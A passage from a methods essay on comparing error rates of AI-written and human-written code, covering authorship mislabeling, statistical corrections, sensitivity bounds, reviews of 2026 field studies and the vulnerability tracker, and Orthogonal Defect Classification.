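Suppose half of the AI changes lack a signature, whether they are faulty or not, and the researcher counts every unsigned change as human.

- Changes labeled "AI": half of 4,000 is 2,000, and half of the 240 faulty ones is 120. The error rate is 120 / 2,000 = 6%.
- Changes labeled "human": 6,000 + 2,000 = 8,000, of which 180 + 120 = 300 are faulty. The error rate is 300 / 8,000 = 3.75%.
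- The ratio is 6 / 3.75 = 1.6.

The AI's measured error rate is accurate because the signed changes are a fair sample of its work, but the human rate is too high because the AI made a quarter of the changes labeled human.

Misclassification is non-differential when an authorship label is equally likely to be wrong for a faulty change and a sound one. On average, it makes the error rates of human and AI changes look more alike than they are. However, *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* points out that random error can still make a single study's estimate of the difference too high.

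The size of the distortion depends on how much of the work the AI does. De Smedt, Merrall and colleagues (2018), in *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, simulated studies of two vaccines. For a flu vaccine that 10% of children had received, wrongly recording unvaccinated children as vaccinated did the most damage. For a whooping cough vaccine with 95% coverage, failing to record vaccinations did. Signatures behave the same way:

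| AI's true share of changes | Ratio if half of AI changes lack a signature | Ratio if 5% of human changes wrongly carry one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.90 | 1.69 |
| 40% | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.20 | 1.99 |

If the company gradually handed more work to agents, and developers kept signing half of that work as their own, the measured ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.2. The AI would seem to be catching up with people, although neither had improved.

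### Labels that depend on the fault

Misclassification of authorship is differential if its frequency depends on whether the work contains an error. This can easily happen because colleagues tend to search the logs and ask the developer which tools she used only after a change breaks something.

*Scientific Opinion of the PPR Panel on the follow‐up of the findings*, a European review of research on pesticides and health, describes two similar biases. People who are ill may be more likely to remember an earlier exposure, and interviewers may question one group more closely than the other.

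Wrong labels could also make AI's error rate look too low. Developers in a hurry might paste code from a chatbot without a signature, and the same haste might let more errors through. They might also deny using AI once a change has failed.

The table covers two cases, one where 80% of the faulty AI changes are labeled correctly and one where 30% are. In both cases, 50% of the sound AI changes are labeled correctly.

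| Step | 80% of faulty AI changes labeled | 30% of faulty AI changes labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes labeled "AI" | 0.8 × 240 = 192 | 0.3 × 240 = 72 |
| Sound changes labeled "AI" | 0.5 × 3,760 = 1,880 | 0.5 × 3,760 = 1,880 |
| Error rate of "AI" changes | 192 / 2,072 = 9.3% | 72 / 1,952 = 3.7% |
| Faulty changes labeled "human" | 180 + 48 = 228 | 180 + 168 = 348 |
| Sound changes labeled "human" | 5,820 + 1,880 = 7,700 | 5,820 + 1,880 = 7,700 |
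| Error rate of "human" changes | 228 / 7,928 = 2.9% | 348 / 8,048 = 4.3% |
| Ratio | 3.2 | 0.85 |

The true ratio is 2.0 in both columns. Searching harder after failures raises the measured ratio to 3.2, and missing more of the faulty AI changes makes people look worse than the AI.

### Correcting for non-differential errors

If the labeling errors are non-differential, a researcher can correct for them using the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of "AI" labels that are right, and the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of "human" labels that are right.

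Let *a* be the AI's true error rate and *h* the human one. Each labeled group is a mixture of the two:

"AI" group's rate = PPV × *a* + (1 − PPV) × *h*

"human" group's rate = (1 − NPV) × *a* + NPV × *h*

Subtracting the second line from the first and collecting terms gives:

observed difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (*a* − *h*)

So the correction is:

true difference = observed difference / (PPV + NPV − 1)

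When half of the signatures go missing at random, every "AI" label is right, so PPV is 1. Of the 8,000 "human" labels, 6,000 are right, so NPV is 0.75. The observed difference is 6 − 3.75 = 2.25 points, and dividing it by 0.75 gives the true difference of 3 points. The human group's observed rate of 3.75% is too high by (1 − NPV) times the true difference, or 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points. Its true rate is 3%, the AI's is 6%, and the ratio is 2.0 again.

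If PPV and NPV add up to 1, the correction divides by zero. The labels then contain no information about who wrote what. The same thing can happen with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct the share of people who test positive for a disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it from the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and specificity (the share of non-cases it clears):

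true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the company, 20% of changes carry an AI signature. The signatures appear on half of the AI's changes (sensitivity 0.5) and on no human changes (specificity 1), so the AI's true share of changes is 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%.

De Smedt and colleagues also use sensitivity and specificity to correct the error rates themselves. They define the inputs to their formulas as rates within each labeled group, but the formulas work only if the inputs are shares of everyone in the study. Entering 120 / 10,000 and 300 / 10,000 here again gives corrected rates of 6% and 3%.

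Sensitivity and specificity are often easier to reuse than PPV and NPV, which depend on the AI's share of the work. But even sensitivity may not carry over. For example, a signing rate measured before a code editor changes its default setting may be useless afterwards. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the Rogan-Gladen method needs unbiased accuracy figures for the particular application.

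The correction also magnifies random error. The 95% margin of error on the company's 3-point difference would be about 0.9 points with perfect labels, but it is about 1.5 points with half of the signatures missing, even if the researcher knows PPV and NPV exactly.

Detector labels are much worse. The best detector in the commit study by Horikawa and colleagues had a PPV of 0.33 and an NPV of about 0.97, so PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.30. A true difference of 3 points would shrink to 0.9, and correcting for this would more than triple both the measured difference and its random error.

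### Why the correction fails for differential errors

The derivation assumes that AI changes have the same error rate whether or not they are labeled correctly. That assumption is false if the labeling depends on the fault.

| Labeled share of faulty AI changes | Error rate of labeled AI changes | Error rate of unlabeled AI changes | Observed difference | "Corrected" difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
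| 50% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |
| 80% | 9.3% | 2.5% | 6.4 points | 8.4 points |
| 30% | 3.7% | 8.2% | −0.6 points | −0.9 points |

The true difference is 3 points in every row. In the last two rows, the correction moves the estimate further from the truth because it enlarges the observed difference regardless of its source.

Detectors probably make differential errors too, because the human changes they wrongly flag tend to be large and therefore faultier than average.

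A placebo test can reveal whether a detector's false alarms are differential, meaning that they fall more often on faulty code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2025) trained a detector on Python functions and used it to study whether developers who rely more on AI produce more code. They repeated their analysis on years before AI coding tools existed, when every "AI" label had to be false. The false labels didn't predict any of their measures of developers' output. A researcher studying errors could similarly check whether the changes a detector flags from those years are faultier than the rest.

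### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct remedy is to find out who actually wrote a sample of the changes. Researchers should sample faulty and sound changes separately because faulty ones are rare. A random sample of 400 of the company's "human" changes would include only about 12 faulty ones.

If the company labels 80% of the faulty AI changes, a researcher could check all 228 faulty changes labeled "human" and 200 of the 7,700 sound changes with that label. She would find that 48 of the faulty changes and about 49 of the 200 sound ones came from the AI, which implies that the AI made about 1,887 of the 7,700. Adding these hidden changes to the labeled ones gives the AI 240 faulty changes out of about 4,007, or 6.0%, and people 180 out of about 5,993, or 3.0%. She would also need to check some changes labeled "AI", though in this example those labels are all correct.

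Such a check needs to compare the share of AI changes that carry the right label among faulty changes with the share among sound ones. The share of "human" labels that are right can mislead. In this example, it is 79% for faulty changes and 76% for sound ones, so the mislabeling looks non-differential. When signatures go missing at random, it is 60% and 76%, so the mislabeling looks differential.

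Reviewers shouldn't know which changes were faulty, or they may search some changes harder and reproduce the bias they are trying to measure. They also make mistakes, especially on hard cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault alarms from industrial machines, corrects for reviewers' errors separately in easy and hard cases. It assumes that reviewers raise false alarms on 5% to 10% of the easy cases and 15% to 30% of the hard ones, because it has no single reliable figure for either.

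Several software studies have checked their authorship labels by hand. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined pull requests from the AIDev dataset. It estimates that 5.5% of those labeled human (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%) show signs that an AI wrote the code or the description. In an audit of 325 merged pull requests labeled as an agent's, a person had made the substantive changes in 6.2%, and another 21.8% were mixed.

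If those were the only wrong labels, PPV + NPV − 1 would be about 0.88, and a true difference of 3 points would appear as 2.6, a mild distortion. But this kind of check cannot find code that a developer generated on her own machine and submitted without any trace of AI use, so 5.5% is closer to a minimum than an estimate of all hidden AI work.

The check also found that automated bots, mostly ones that update the other software a project depends on, had opened about 21% of the "human" requests. If the bots' changes never introduced an error and people's own changes had an error rate of 3%, the "human" rate would come out at 2.4%, which would make the AI look worse by comparison even if every AI change were labeled correctly.

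Other checks cover only the "AI" labels. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports a manual check of the metadata and messages of 100 commits attributed to AI tools. This confirms that the signatures are there, but a person may have written a signed commit, and the check did not cover unsigned commits. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 commits with genuine AI signatures and judged that people had written seven of them (4.8%), with the signature only recording the agent as co-author.

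### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

If nobody can check enough changes, researchers can see how much the result varies under different assumptions. Suppose they have only the company's observed rates of 6% and 3.75%, a ratio of 1.6. They are confident that every "AI" label is right but don't know how many AI changes lack a label. The table shows the true ratio for several possibilities.

| | 40% of faulty AI changes labeled | 50% labeled | 60% labeled |
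|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of sound AI changes labeled | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 50% labeled | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 60% labeled | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

On the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the labeling errors are non-differential, the true ratio is always above the observed 1.6. Off the diagonal, modest differences in labeling can triple the ratio or reverse it.

Epidemiologists do the same with medical data. *Vitamin D and Calcium Supplement Use and High-Risk Breast Cancer* tested which errors in women's reports of taking supplements would reverse its finding. Non-differential errors would reverse it only if the reports were very inaccurate, with a sensitivity below 0.6 and a specificity below 0.3. Differential errors could reverse it even if the reports were better than that, as long as women without cancer reported more accurately than women with it. The study describes this as unlikely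 because women with cancer are expected to report more accurately.

In a probabilistic version, a computer draws thousands of plausible sensitivities and specificities, corrects the result with each and reports the spread. *Cat exposure and asthma outcomes in a cohort of children* used this method with three sets of assumptions, all with non-differential errors, and each gave a range that included both harm and protection. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* ran one non-differential scenario and two differential ones, which is a better model for studies of AI authorship.

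Rahman, Begoug and Shihab ran a simpler analysis on AI-written code. They measured how soon someone modifies a line after it is merged, and a ratio below 1 means that AI lines last longer than human ones. They supposed that 2.8%, 5.5% or 8.9% of the code labelled human was AI-written. For each share, they assumed in turn that these hidden AI lines never changed, changed as often as known AI lines, and changed as often as human lines. For agents working under a developer's supervision, the ratio stayed between 0.78 and 0.87.

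But their formula mixes hidden AI code into the human group's rate, which already includes that code, instead of removing it. In the company's case of randomly lost signatures, it would raise the human rate from 3.75% to 0.75 × 3.75 + 0.25 × 6 = 4.3%. The correct calculation is (3.75 − 0.25 × 6) / 0.75 = 3%.

Calculated correctly, their ratio would be roughly 0.70 to 0.78, which slightly strengthens their conclusion. A bigger limitation for studies of errors is that they include no scenario in which hidden AI code does worse than human code, the assumption most likely to overturn a finding in the AI's favor.

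Researchers who know how many authorship labels are wrong, but not which ones, can still calculate the highest and lowest possible error rates. Suppose 120 of the 2,000 changes labeled "AI" are faulty, as are 300 of the 8,000 labeled "human", and the only wrong labels are on 2,000 "human" changes that the AI made. If those 2,000 include all 300 faulty ones, the AI's error rate is 420 / 4,000 = 10.5% and people's is zero. If they include none, the AI's rate is 120 / 4,000 = 3% and people's is 300 / 6,000 = 5%. So even an exact count of the wrong labels doesn't show who has the higher error rate here.

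Bounds are more useful when fewer labels are wrong. In the company's data, the human error rate could be higher than the AI's only if at least 857 of the changes labeled "human", or 10.7%, were the AI's. If 8.9% were the AI's, the top of the interval that Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found, the AI's error rate would still be higher in the worst case, at 4.4% against 4.1%.

### Changes with more than one author

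Many changes contain both AI and human work. One approach is to weight each change by the share that AI wrote, as Google's byte-level study does for warnings.

This is fairer than counting every mixed change as AI work, but it still distorts the comparison. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 4,000 AI changes are half human, with an error rate of 4.5%, and the rest stay as before. Counting the mixed changes as AI work gives a ratio of 1.88, and weighting gives 1.86. Both ratios understate the difference between pure AI and pure human work. Weighting does so because it adds the mixed changes' error rate to both sides.

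Reporting mixed changes as a third group is better, and here would show rates of 3%, 4.5% and 6%. If the AI's share takes many different values, researchers can plot the error rate against it. The plot may not be a straight line, because a developer's edits might remove the agent's errors or introduce new ones where the two authors' code meets.

Researchers who weight error rates should also state whether they count lines or pull requests. In the data of Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, a single pull request contains 41.7% of all lines attributed to the agent Devin. Mislabeling that request would affect a comparison by lines far more than a comparison by requests.

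### Errors traced to the wrong change

Even when every authorship label is correct, a bug traced to the wrong commit counts against whoever wrote that commit. Checking signatures won't reveal this second source of mislabeling.

Suppose every label in the company is right, but the tracing method picks the wrong change for a quarter of the 420 errors.

| Where the wrong traces land | AI's apparent error rate | People's apparent error rate | Ratio |
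|---|---|---|---|
| On changes at random | 5.6% | 3.3% | 1.7 |
| 80% on AI changes | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.5 |
| 80% on human changes | 5.0% | 3.7% | 1.4 |

Where wrong traces land depends on the method, since some versions of SZZ favor large commits and others recent ones.

High agreement between two tracing methods can hide this problem. Khosravani and Mockus attributed each bug to the last commit to the same file before the fix, and compared the results with line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases. The two methods agreed on whether to attribute the bug to an AI or a person in 99% of cases, but the simpler method attributed 2.0% of cases to AI and SZZ 1.1%. They could agree this often despite the nearly twofold difference because both attributed so few bugs to AI.

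The error rates of the AI and human groups can be wrong because changes have the wrong authorship labels, because bugs were traced to the wrong changes, or both. To check for both problems, a researcher can take a sample of bugs, have someone who can't see the labels identify the change that caused each one, and only then look up who wrote that change.

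## Field studies of errors in AI-written and human-written code

Two 2026 studies that started from the AIDev pull requests reached different conclusions about whether agents' code has more bugs than people's. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that agents' merged requests needed a follow-up fix more often than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) found that agents' requests introduced slightly fewer bugs than people's. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies counted.

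### Fixes within 30 days of a merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied GitHub projects with at least 500 stars, a rough measure of popularity. For each merged pull request, they looked for a later one that might have fixed it. The later request had to be merged into the same project within 30 days, have a "fix" label in the dataset and change at least one of the same files. Files that nearly every pull request changes, such as changelogs, didn't count.

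Two requests can change the same file for unrelated reasons, so two of the researchers read 50 pairs and judged whether the later request fixed something the earlier one had introduced. They agreed on 45. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged the other 4,716 pairs. A researcher rechecked a sample of its verdicts and found that 27 of 30 confirmed fixes were right for agents' requests, and 27 of 30 for people's.

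| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged requests with a full 30 days of follow-up | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.68% (74) | 2.34% (95) |

The odds of a fix, meaning the number of requests that needed one divided by the number that didn't, were 74/1,938 for agents and 95/3,968 for people, an odds ratio of 1.59. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared the two groups only within the 218 projects that had both, in case agents tend to work in buggier projects. The ratio was then 1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

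The "human" group may include automated bots, which could make this ratio too high. Bots that update dependencies often change only the kind of file that the search ignores, so many of their requests could never have a candidate fix. If bots opened 21% of the group's requests, as in the sample that Rahman, Begoug and Shihab checked, and their changes never needed a fix, the rate for people would be 2.34 / 0.79 = 2.96%. The ratio of agents' rate to people's would then be 1.24 instead of 1.57.

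The search may also find agents' fixes more easily. The agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' requests, while people opened 89.1% of the fixes to people's requests. An agent may open a separate pull request for every small repair, while a developer working by hand may put several repairs into a larger request or commit one directly to the main copy, which this search doesn't cover. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that applying identical rules to both groups keeps the comparison fair, but that is true only if both groups package their repairs in much the same way.

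### Tracing back from the fix

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues worked backward from fixes to causes in Python projects with at least 100 stars. They divided the period in which each project used agents into quarters and drew equal numbers of merged requests by agents and by people from each quarter, for a total of 2,275 from each group. They then looked for commits whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix", and traced those fixes back with the SZZ tool PyDriller.

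In all four quarters, agents' requests were less likely than people's to contain a bug-introducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the fourth quarter (p = 0.021), and the effect was negligible even then. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that agents' work is not associated with a higher risk of defects.

But nobody checked the traced bugs one by one, and earlier tests of SZZ found many mistakes in both steps. Suppose 3.7% of agents' requests and 2.3% of people's really introduce a bug, and the method wrongly flags another 15% of each. The measured rates would be 18.7% and 17.3%. With 2,275 requests in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points, so sampling error could easily hide or reverse the real 1.4-point gap.

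Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also report that the share of agents' requests that introduced bugs fell between the second and third quarters, and they suggest that models and reviewers may have improved. A simpler explanation is that people had less time to find and fix bugs in the later requests, because the data end on November 20, 2025.

Khosravani and Mockus used commits instead of pull requests in their census of code repositories. For each bug fix that a person committed, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the agent's share of these previous commits by its share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 means that agents' commits precede bug fixes as often as chance would predict. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, and 0.38 and 0.56 for two open-source agents, OpenHands and Aider.

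These figures look very good for agents, but the method counts only the fixes that people made. Agents repair much of their own work, and those repairs drop out of the calculation. The fixing shares that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured show how much this could matter:

- Suppose an agent makes 10% of a project's commits and 10 of its 100 errors, so it is exactly as error-prone as the people.
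- People fix 27.4% of the agent's errors, or 2.7, and 89.1% of their own 90, or 80.2.
- The agent's errors are then 3.3% of those that people fix. Dividing by the agent's 10% share of commits gives 0.33.

This matches the figure for Claude Code, even though the agent in the example is no better than the people. If the agent's error rate were 1.62 times theirs, the result would still be only 0.52. The exact match is a coincidence, since the fixing shares come mostly from pull requests by other agents, but the bias could be large enough to produce the whole effect.

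Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios the weakest evidence among their quality measures, for another reason. Their archive is missing between 15% and 46% of the commits made after adoption, so the previous commit they see is often not the actual previous one.

Their figures on reverts don't depend on finding the previous commit. Projects reverted Claude Code's commits less often than people's (1.1% compared with 1.6%), but reverted OpenHands' commits more often than people's (1.38% compared with 1.03%).

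None of these three methods would link the refund bug to the agent. The fix came in week 6, after the 30-day window had closed. It only added lines, so SZZ has nothing to trace. The formatting bot made the previous commit to the file.

### Vulnerabilities with an AI signature

Researchers at Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) count a rarer and more serious kind of error. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of security vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. Its name comes from "vibe coding", the practice of letting an AI write software without reading the result closely. The Vibe Security Radar site describes a pipeline that works roughly like this:

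1. It collects public security advisories, the notices that warn users about a vulnerability. Many have a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability.
2. It looks for the commit that fixed each one, using links in the advisories and searches on GitHub.
3. It traces the fix back to earlier commits with `git blame`, but only in files that a language model judges relevant to the vulnerability.
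4. It checks those earlier commits for the signatures of 40 AI tools, such as co-author lines and bots' email addresses. It ignores ordinary automation bots.
5. A language model works out the root cause from the fix, then judges whether each signed commit introduced it. If it finds every signed commit unrelated or unlikely, the case is dropped.

By March 20, 2026, the researchers had examined 43,849 advisories and confirmed 74 cases. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that 14 of these were critical and 25 high in severity. Four days later, the project's dashboard showed 78 cases from 46,831 advisories.

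Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, described the 74 cases as a lower bound in an email quoted in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. He rejected dividing them by the total number of advisories to conclude that AI causes 0.17% of vulnerabilities. He said the other advisories are not known to concern human-written code: "It means we could not detect AI involvement in those cases."

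Most of the pipeline's steps lose cases. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories have a known fix, which leaves about 11,200 that the researchers can trace. Fixes that only add lines, such as those that insert a missing permission check, are lost at the `git blame` step. The language model receives only commits that already carry a signature, so it can remove false cases but can't recover AI-written code that lacks one.

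Zhao's example of lost signatures is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with more than 300 security advisories. His team believes that its developers relied heavily on AI, but could confirm only about 20 cases because the developers had removed most of the traces. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, he estimates that the true overall total is five to ten times the detected one, or roughly 400 to 700. This estimate is his judgment from looking at such projects, not a measurement.

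A few of the 78 may also be wrong. The site warns that its language model may misclassify borderline cases, but it gives no error rate. Its method description lists a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, while recent dashboard entries list GPT-5.4 as the verifier. Zhao also told The Register that AI-generated code "contributed to" the vulnerabilities, a weaker claim than the dashboard's that it introduced them.

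The count doesn't give a fair comparison of AI tools either. Claude Code appears most often, which Zhao says is mainly because it signs its commits. He says it always does this, though users can switch the signature off. Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace.

The 78 cases are only 0.7% of the traceable advisories, while Claude Code alone made more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in a single month, according to Zhao. This difference does not show that AI writes safer code than people do. Many vulnerabilities stay hidden for years, so many of those disclosed in early 2026 probably date from before coding agents existed. Comparing AI with people would require knowing when people wrote the rest of the vulnerable code.

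The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Agents wrote more code over this period, but more signatures or a more intensive search for vulnerabilities in a few projects would also raise the count. Five of the ten most recent cases on the dashboard are in OpenClaw.

### Errors per request or per line

Agents' changes are sometimes much larger than people's, as in Google's C++ data, so the result can depend on whether errors are counted per change or per line of code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) shows this by comparing five agents with one another. The study covered 1,210 of the agents' merged bug-fix pull requests in Python projects, and ran SonarQube, a program that checks code for likely problems, on each project before and after the merge.

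| Agent | Requests | Requests that added a problem | Problems per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 949 | 13.2% | 0.5 |
| Copilot | 106 | 20.8% | 2.2 |
| Devin | 100 | 26.0% | 1.0 |
| Cursor | 40 | 22.5% | 8.3 |
| Claude Code | 15 | 53.3% | 4.6 |

Cursor averaged 8.3 problems per request, about 17 times Codex's average, but a single request accounts for 233 of Cursor's 331 problems. Without it, Cursor's average falls to 2.5. When Cynthia and colleagues divided the problems by the number of changed lines, the agents' typical rates were similar, with no statistically significant difference, although Cursor's was still somewhat higher. The test could have missed a substantial difference because it included only 15 requests from Claude Code and 40 from Cursor.

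Most of these problems would not count as bugs in the other studies. SonarQube classed 1,059 of the 1,190 as "code smells", such as repeated text or overly complicated functions, and 48 as bugs. Sixteen of Claude Code's 17 bugs broke the same rule, against calling a function with the wrong number of arguments.

Comparing errors per changed line is not always fairer than comparing errors per task. If an agent writes 300 lines for a task that a person would finish in 100, and both make one error per 100 lines, their rates are equal but the agent's version has three errors instead of one. Errors per task is the more useful measure for deciding whether to delegate a task, while errors per line is more useful for deciding how much code a reviewer can safely check at a time.

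Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count per pull request and do not adjust their ratio of 1.62 for size. They separately compared agents' requests from the same project that changed the same number of files, and found that a request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Requests with many commits are probably harder tasks, and nobody has shown that the agents and people compared in the 1.62 ratio had equally hard tasks.

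### Labels, tasks and models

The studies also differ in what they count as AI work and in the period they cover.

| Study | How it links an error to a change | What marks work as AI | Latest work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | A later request that repairs it, checked by a person or a language model | Agents' traces in AIDev | About May 2025, for the comparison with people |
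| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Keywords and SZZ | Branch names, bot accounts, signatures | November 2025 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Previous commit to the same file | Bot accounts, signatures, tags on authors' names | About November 2025 |
| Cynthia and colleagues | SonarQube's warnings before and after the merge | Agents' traces in AIDev | July 2025 |
| Vibe Security Radar | `git blame`, then a language model | Signatures | March 2026 |

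All of these studies either exclude AI code that left no trace or count it as human, which usually makes the AI and human groups look more alike. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues left bot accounts out of their human group. Changes from these accounts rarely cause bugs, so excluding them may explain part of the gap between their result and the ratio of 1.62.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, avoided some of these problems by searching for developers' comments saying that an AI wrote the code. They compared this code with human-written code of similar length from the same project, written before the first sign of AI use there. They found rather small differences on more than 50 measures, including complexity, style and security. Their human-written sample contains unusually little AI-written code, but developers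 who write such comments may also check the AI's code more carefully than those who don't.

**Tasks.** Khosravani and Mockus report that new features make up 43.0% of agents' pull requests in AIDev and 29.4% of people's. New features plausibly need more follow-up fixes than changes to documentation, for example. If they needed fixes twice as often as other work, this difference alone would produce a ratio of about 1.1. Even if every follow-up fix repaired a new feature, the ratio would be 1.46. So the broad type of task probably explains some but not all of the excess, though tasks of the same type can still differ in difficulty.

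Commits show the opposite pattern, as they did for Devin. Of Claude Code's commits, 55.4% mention fixing a bug in their messages, compared with 41.8% of people's commits in the same projects. Studies of commits and pull requests could therefore disagree even if both were accurate.

**Models.** The 1.62 ratio comes from older agents than its publication date suggests. The data on human pull requests end on June 28, 2025, and each pull request needs 30 days of follow-up, so the last ones in the comparison merged around May 29. OpenAI announced Codex on May 16, so most of the Codex pull requests in the comparison date from that agent's first two weeks. Cursor contributed only four pull requests, and none of Copilot's had a verified fix, so nearly all of the 74 fixes concern Codex and Devin.

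The study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues covers about six more months, in which both the agents and their users probably improved. This could be one reason for the different results, but the studies' methods differ too much for a comparison to show whether agents' error rates fell.

### Which comparisons deserve the most weight

The within-project comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is the best evidence here on whether merged work by agents needs more repair than merged work by people. Both groups come from the same projects and were followed for the same length of time, and a person or a tested model read every suspected fix. The comparison supports a moderate excess of repairs for agents in early 2025, possibly smaller than 1.62 because of the bots. It provides little evidence about newer models.

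The comparison also covers only errors that got past review, so the excess doesn't necessarily mean that agents write worse code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' requests have no recorded human review. If agents' code is checked less than human code, more errors will remain in it after the merge, even if agents make no more errors than humans do.

The study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues deserves less weight because nobody verified its bugs, but its balanced samples are still useful evidence against a very large difference. If agents' requests had introduced bugs four times as often as people's, even a noisy method would probably have shown it. The two results are therefore compatible with agents' requests introducing bugs modestly more often, a difference that careful checking can detect but SZZ can't.

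The census ratios deserve the least weight as evidence of error rates, because they leave out the fixes that agents made and rely on an incomplete archive. The SonarQube study has no human group, so it can help readers choose between agents but not between an agent and a person. The vulnerability list shows that AI-written code has put real users at risk, and its individual cases are worth studying, but it can't show how often this happens or whether people would have done better.

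Google's study has much better authorship records than any of these, but it counts warnings and reverts instead of confirmed bugs. A company with such records could combine them with the 30-day check on its own projects. Because errors are rare, it would need about 2,500 merged requests of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 3.68% and 2.34%.

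## Classifying errors by type and phase of origin

A count of fixes gives a missing check and a misunderstood request the same weight, although they need different remedies. Software companies have long sorted their errors by kind to find out which step of their process is failing. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues at IBM proposed one such scheme, Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), in a 1992 paper of the same name. ODC lets developers learn from their defects while a project is still under way. It is "orthogonal" because it describes each defect by several attributes that don't overlap, so the value of one doesn't determine the value of another.

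### What the finder and the fixer record

In the version IBM later published as a manual, the person who finds a defect records three attributes and the person who fixes it records five. The last column gives their values for the refund bug.

| Attribute | Recorded by | What it describes | Refund bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Finder | What someone was doing when the defect appeared | Ordinary use by a customer |
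| Trigger | Finder | The condition that exposed it | An unusual input, a negative amount |
| Impact | Finder | The effect on the customer | A feature gives the wrong result |
| Target | Fixer | What needed repair, such as the design or the code | Code |
| Type | Fixer | The kind of change that removes the defect | Checking |
| Qualifier | Fixer | Whether something was missing, incorrect or superfluous | Missing |
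| Source | Fixer | Where the faulty part came from | Developed in-house |
| Age | Fixer | Whether the part was new, old, rewritten or the result of an earlier fix | New |

The trigger is more useful for evaluating the testing than the code. If customers keep running into defects exposed by unusual inputs, the tests include too few such inputs. Chillarege and Prasad (2002) used triggers this way in *Test and Development Process Retrospective* to look for the probable cause of delays in testing a product.

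The source attribute is the natural place to record AI involvement. In IBM's manual, it has four values: developed in-house, reused from a library, outsourced, and ported from another system. The agent's fee function has to be classified as developed in-house, which makes it indistinguishable from code that the developer typed. A fifth value, "AI-generated", would separate the two, and a sixth for AI code that a person later edited would cover the line where the developer changed the rounding. Both values would identify who produced the faulty part, but not why it was faulty.

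### Reading the process from the mix of types

The 1992 paper has eight defect types and links each one to the step of the work where it usually arises.

| Type | What the fix changes | Step it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A substantial feature that is missing or wrong | Design |
| Interface | How parts of the program call each other | Detailed design |
| Algorithm | How the program computes a result, within the same overall design | Detailed design |
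| Timing/serialization | The order in which processes use something they share | Detailed design |
| Checking | Tests of a value before the program uses it | Detailed design or coding |
| Assignment | The value that the program gives a variable | Coding |
| Build/package/merge | How the pieces go together into a release | Tools for managing versions |
| Documentation | Manuals and notes | Writing the documentation |

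A team tracks the mix of defect types over time. Function defects should make up a smaller share as a project advances, because the design comes first and people have had the longest time to correct it. If they make up 15% of the defects in early tests and 30% in the final ones, the design was probably not finished when coding began, and more testing of the code is the wrong remedy.

For a single bug, the type is much weaker evidence of the phase of origin, because the type depends on how the bug was fixed. The second developer added a guard, so the refund bug is a checking defect, which points to detailed design or coding. If she had instead agreed on a refund policy with whoever wrote the request and implemented that policy, the same bug would have been a function defect, which points to design.

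Agents also blur the steps that the types are supposed to separate. An agent may plan, write and test a feature in one session from a single prompt. Many function defects in its work could then come from either the prompt or the agent's plan, and you can't tell which from the mix of types.

### Where errors enter and where people find them

A team can also record each error's phase of origin directly and compare it with the phase in which someone found the error. Suppose the shop does this for 40 errors.

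| Error entered in | Found in review of the request | Found in code review or tests | Found by customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Coding | – | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Total | 4 | 27 | 9 | 40 |

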